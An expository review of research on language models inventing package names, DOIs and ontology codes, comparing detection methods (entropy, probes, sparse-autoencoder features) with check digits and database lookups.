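In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that nobody could satisfy, some for mathematically impossible algorithms and others for packages that don't exist. The models wrote code with no real basis in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. In most of the rest, they gave a sound answer, for instance by correcting a misspelled name. They could easily have been more cautious, since they wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that did have a solution.

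Requests for nonexistent packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, fooled the models 94% of the time, compared with 14% for misspelled names of real packages. One fictional package, dotenv-vault-lite, fooled 16 of the 17 models. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, gave an install command, configuration options and a security tip for it.

A misspelling is close to a name that appears often in the model's training data, so the model can use that name to correct it. A fictional name like express-fastrouter combines ordinary words as real package names do, and there is no familiar name that shows it to be wrong. The model would have to detect that the name never appeared in its training data, which is hard if many real packages are also rare there. *PhantomBench* (2026) similarly found that models treat nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare real ones.

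Bigger models were much better at spotting impossible tasks than nonexistent names.

| Share of requests that fooled the models | Up to 7 billion parameters | 14 to 32 billion | 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical impossibilities | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| All plausible but nonexistent packages and features | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| Nonexistent npm and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |

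A model can infer that an algorithm is impossible from general principles that appear often in its training data. No such principle rules out a name like express-fastrouter or a well-formed DOI. However, the last row is based on only 22 requests, and the study didn't include the leading closed models. MiniMax-M3, which did best overall, failed on half of those 22.

These requests also differ from a request for a DOI because the user supplied the false name and implied that it was real. The results therefore measure how often models accept a nonexistent identifier rather than how often they invent one.

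In 19% of the hallucinated responses, the model warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. This suggests that the model registered uncertainty but failed to act on it, although the automated judge agreed with human labels on this kind of behaviour only 67% of the time.

Models also hallucinated more often when the request was for an example for internal documentation (64%) than when the user claimed to be learning the language (43%). Dasu and colleagues suggest that models comply more readily when a task sounds like routine work that someone has already approved. Filling in the DOI column of a reference list is also routine work, so a model may be more likely to invent a DOI there than when someone asks whether it knows one.

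## What detectors and lookups show about the cause

A model that warns that a package may not exist, then writes the install command anyway, has expressed uncertainty openly. Researchers have also looked for less obvious signs of uncertainty in models' repeated answers, probabilities and internal vectors, which can help distinguish between explanations for wrong codes. A model that never stored the code for tremor should spread its probability over many candidates and give a different code each time, whereas a model that has linked tremor to ataxia's code should repeat that code with no sign of uncertainty.

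### Whether the answer changes

Bombieri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was more accurate on GO codes when its answers were stable. ICD-10 codes showed the same pattern. Across 50 groups of 20 codes, sorted by popularity, the rank correlation between stability and accuracy was 0.87 when the researchers varied the temperature and 0.77 when they varied the language of the question. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.54. The least stable answers were mostly about rare codes, as we would expect if the models had learned little about them in training.

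Missing storage can't explain every wrong code, though. When Groza and colleagues ran GPT-4 five times on the same texts, 28% of its wrong HPO codes appeared in all five runs. A model choosing at random among ten equally likely codes would pick the same one five times in a row only once in 10,000 tries. GPT-4 must have favoured particular wrong codes, perhaps because it confused similar terms or fell back on a few popular codes. Comparing repeated answers can't catch these errors, because the wrong code is the same each time.

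### How far the probability spreads

Researchers can also measure the doubt in a single answer from the probabilities of its tokens. The usual measure is entropy:

*entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)*

Each *p* is the probability of one possible next token. Entropy is 0 bits if one token has probability 1, and about 10 bits if 1,000 three-digit tokens each have probability 1/1,000.

High entropy should be a clearer warning in a code than in a sentence, because only one continuation of a code is correct. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) found that detectors work better when they are given the tokens the model wrote as well as their probabilities. One reason may be that the same entropy means different things for different tokens. However, the paper studied hallucinations in general, and nobody seems to have published how well entropy detects wrong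 digits specifically.

Semantic entropy deals with synonyms by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and measuring the spread across the groups. This grouping hardly helps with codes, because two different codes almost never mean the same thing.

### Probes that flag false details

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag false details while a model is writing. They had five open models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each detail as supported or not. The simplest probe reads the vector at each token, close to the last layer, and computes

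*probability of an error = σ(weights × vector + constant)*

where σ again turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. A stronger version, called a LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's own parameters. Each detail gets the highest score of any of its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them, such as the last digits of a year.

The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen false detail higher than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

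| Detector | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The trivia test was easier partly because it left out questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

In Llama 3.1 8B's answers, the probes did about equally well on each type of detail with at least 200 examples, of which dates, people and organizations were the most common. The model's internal signs of error therefore don't seem weaker for dates than for other details. We can't conclude much about codes, because the labels can treat a journal name, volume and page range as a single detail, so a probe could flag a false reference without detecting anything wrong with its numbers.

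It is also unclear what the probes detect. They worked nearly as well on text that other models had written, with AUCs typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The signal can't just be a trace of a failed attempt to recall the fact, because the model that read the text hadn't made that attempt. The probes may detect that a detail is unfamiliar, or that it is the sort of detail models often get wrong. The model wouldn't need to have the right answer stored in either case.

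The LoRA probe found 72% of the false details in the long factual answers when the researchers allowed it to flag 10% of the true ones. If it did equally well on a list of 100 codes, 30 of them wrong, it would catch about 22 of the wrong codes, miss the other 8, and flag 7 correct ones. The labels were also imperfect. In a separate test, the labelling process caught 80.6% of the errors researchers had planted and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged details.

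Asking the model whether its own sentence contained a hallucination worked less well. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 for sentences from long answers.

Obeso and colleagues then used the probe to make models abstain. If any token's score passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with a reply such as "I don't know". The table, calculated from the published rates, shows the effect on Llama 3.3 70B's SimpleQA answers.

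| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 21% | 55% | 24% |
| With the probe | 10% | 9% | 81% |

The probe removed about five in six of the wrong answers, so the model carries a signal that it normally doesn't use. But the probe also removed more than half of the right answers, and it couldn't supply missing ones. Poor decisions about when to answer can explain why a model writes a false code instead of leaving a blank, but not why it lacks the true one.

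A similar trade-off appears when models are compared without probes. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5% of questions and GPT-4o declined 3.0%. GPT-4o gave more wrong answers (about 63% against about 16%) but also more right ones (34.4% against 19.2%).

### Features that favour a wrong number

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, looked for more specific signals in Gemma 2 9B. They used sparse autoencoders to split the model's vectors into features, and scored each feature by

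*activity × (push towards the wrong token − push towards the right token)*

A detector that used the 100 highest-scoring features reached an AUC of 0.93 on questions from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and 0.80 on trivia questions from a dataset it had not trained on. Semantic entropy reached 0.63 on HaluEval and 0.72 on the trivia questions, while SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers, reached 0.64 on both. Half of the HaluEval errors were numerical, but the results don't include a separate score for them.

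Two of the features were linked to wrong numbers. In the examples where one was most active, the model always gave the year 1993. The other was linked to shifted values, such as a year four years too late or an amount 0.2 billion too low. Features like these could make a model repeat the same wrong answer, which repeated sampling doesn't detect. The repeated 1993 also resembles the "USD 3.3 billion" that Li and Liu's fine-tuned model repeatedly inserted into its summaries.

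However, Chen and colleagues selected these features partly because they were highly active only in wrong answers, so the close match between features and errors is partly a result of the selection. They leave interventions on the features to future work, so we don't know whether the model would have given the right number if the features had been inactive.

High scores on HaluEval also call for caution. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUCs of at least 0.997 for probes on HaluEval's question-answering part, while methods based on repeated sampling did no better than chance. Scores that close to perfect may only reflect differences in wording between the right and wrong answers.

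*PARALLAX* (2026) tests for this problem by giving a detector only the text, without the model's internal vectors. If that detector does as well as one that uses the vectors, the vectors add no evidence about what the model knows. Trained probes still averaged 0.88 across twelve models on HaluBench, one of the datasets for which the models generated answers during the test, so there is probably a real signal. However, detectors without labelled examples to learn from were close to chance.

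### What check digits and databases catch

The last digit of a 13-digit ISBN, the number that identifies a book, is a check digit, like the one in SNOMED CT codes. To test 978-0-306-40615-7, one multiplies the digits by 1 and 3 in turn and adds the results:

*9 + 21 + 8 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 6 + 12 + 0 + 18 + 1 + 15 + 7 = 100*

The number passes because the total is a multiple of 10. If a model writes 7 instead of the 5, the total becomes 106 and the number fails. The test catches every change to a single digit, but it misses some swaps. For example, swapping the neighbouring 6 and 1 gives 978-0-306-40165-7, which has a total of 90 and passes.

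An existence check looks the code up in a database. It catches invented codes if the database is complete, but a misassigned code passes both tests because it is a real code. To catch a misassigned code, one has to compare the name in the database with the name of the intended item. For ISBNs, the checks work as follows:

| What the model wrote | Check digit | Existence check | Comparing names |
|---|---|---|---|
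| A nonexistent ISBN, one digit away from the right one | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Random digits | Catches 9 in 10 | Catches nearly all | Catches nearly all |
| Another book's ISBN | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

GO codes have no check digit, and checking whether each code exists would barely improve GPT-4's accuracy. Of the GO codes Bombieri and colleagues collected from it, 12.7% were right, and removing every invented code would raise that share to only 13.6%. For ICD-10, where more of the wrong codes were invented, the share would rise from 37.5% to 46.2%.

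GPT-4 could evidently write valid GO codes, so most of its errors came from linking codes to the wrong terms. But the newer models tested on SNOMED CT without a database had trouble producing a valid code at all, perhaps because they remembered only part of it. In most settings, more than 99% of their hallucinated codes had the wrong check digit, so a simple calculation would have caught nearly all of them.

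### When the model only has to supply the name

A lookup tests what happens when the model doesn't need to remember the code. In *Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)*, Caufield, Hegde and colleagues (2024) built a system in which a language model reads a text and fills in a template with the names it finds. Ordinary software then searches for each name in a database and adds its code. In a recipe, for example, the model picks out "garlic powder" and the software adds FOODON:03301844, its code in a vocabulary of foods.

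They tested the system on 100 random terms from each of three vocabularies, giving the model all 100 terms in one prompt. The table shows two of the vocabularies, GO and MONDO (a disease vocabulary).

| Correct codes out of 100 | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with lookup | GPT-4 Turbo alone | GPT-4 Turbo with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO | 3 | 98 | Declined | 97 |
| MONDO | 0 or 1 | 97 | 0 or 1 | 18 |

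The third vocabulary covered mouse anatomy. The system got all 100 terms right, while GPT-3.5 alone repeatedly gave codes from a human anatomy vocabulary.

Problems with binding, such as mixing up the 100 terms in the prompt, probably explain little of GPT-3.5's low score of 3 on GO. It got only 6.1% of GO codes right when Bombieri and colleagues asked for them one at a time, and a difference of three codes in 100 could easily be chance.

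Caufield and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 18 on MONDO, sometimes misread the names. For example, it shortened "UV-induced skin damage, susceptibility to" to "skin damage", which no longer matches the right entry. They counted an answer as correct only if the name was unchanged. Forgotten codes can't explain the score, because the software supplied the codes. The database can't be the main problem either, since GPT-3.5 scored 97 with the same vocabulary.

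The high scores also depended on the prompt containing the exact official names. In a harder test, the system had to read 500 abstracts, find the chemicals that caused diseases, and give the codes for both. In its best setting, it found 32% of the expected pairs, and 69% of the pairs it gave were right. Most of the errors came from misunderstanding how the chemicals and diseases were related, not from making things up.

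With a lookup, the model doesn't have to produce codes from memory, and most wrong codes disappear. But the lookup removes storage, recall and digit-by-digit writing all at once, so it can't show which of them fails. A more precise test would be to give the model the right record and have it copy the code. If the model still made many mistakes, writing the digits would be a major cause.

SimpleQA Verified comes close to this test, because models with search tools look up the information but still write the answers themselves. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect performance with tools, though they give no figure. Without tools, the best model got 55.3% of the questions right. The questions include many dates and numbers, so writing digits is probably not a major obstacle when the model has the answer in front of it.

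However, the near-perfect result partly reflects how the questions were selected. The researchers used models with search to find sources that disagreed, then removed clearly ambiguous questions and any question with a numerical answer for which a source differed from the official answer by more than 5%. This removed many of the questions on which a search would have misled a model. The benchmark also contains few codes.

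Models that cite papers do much worse, even when they can search. The models Rao and Callison-Burch tested failed to give the correct DOI for about a quarter of papers, partly because they often wrote the reference from memory after finding the right paper. SPIRES avoids that mistake because the software, not the model, copies the code.
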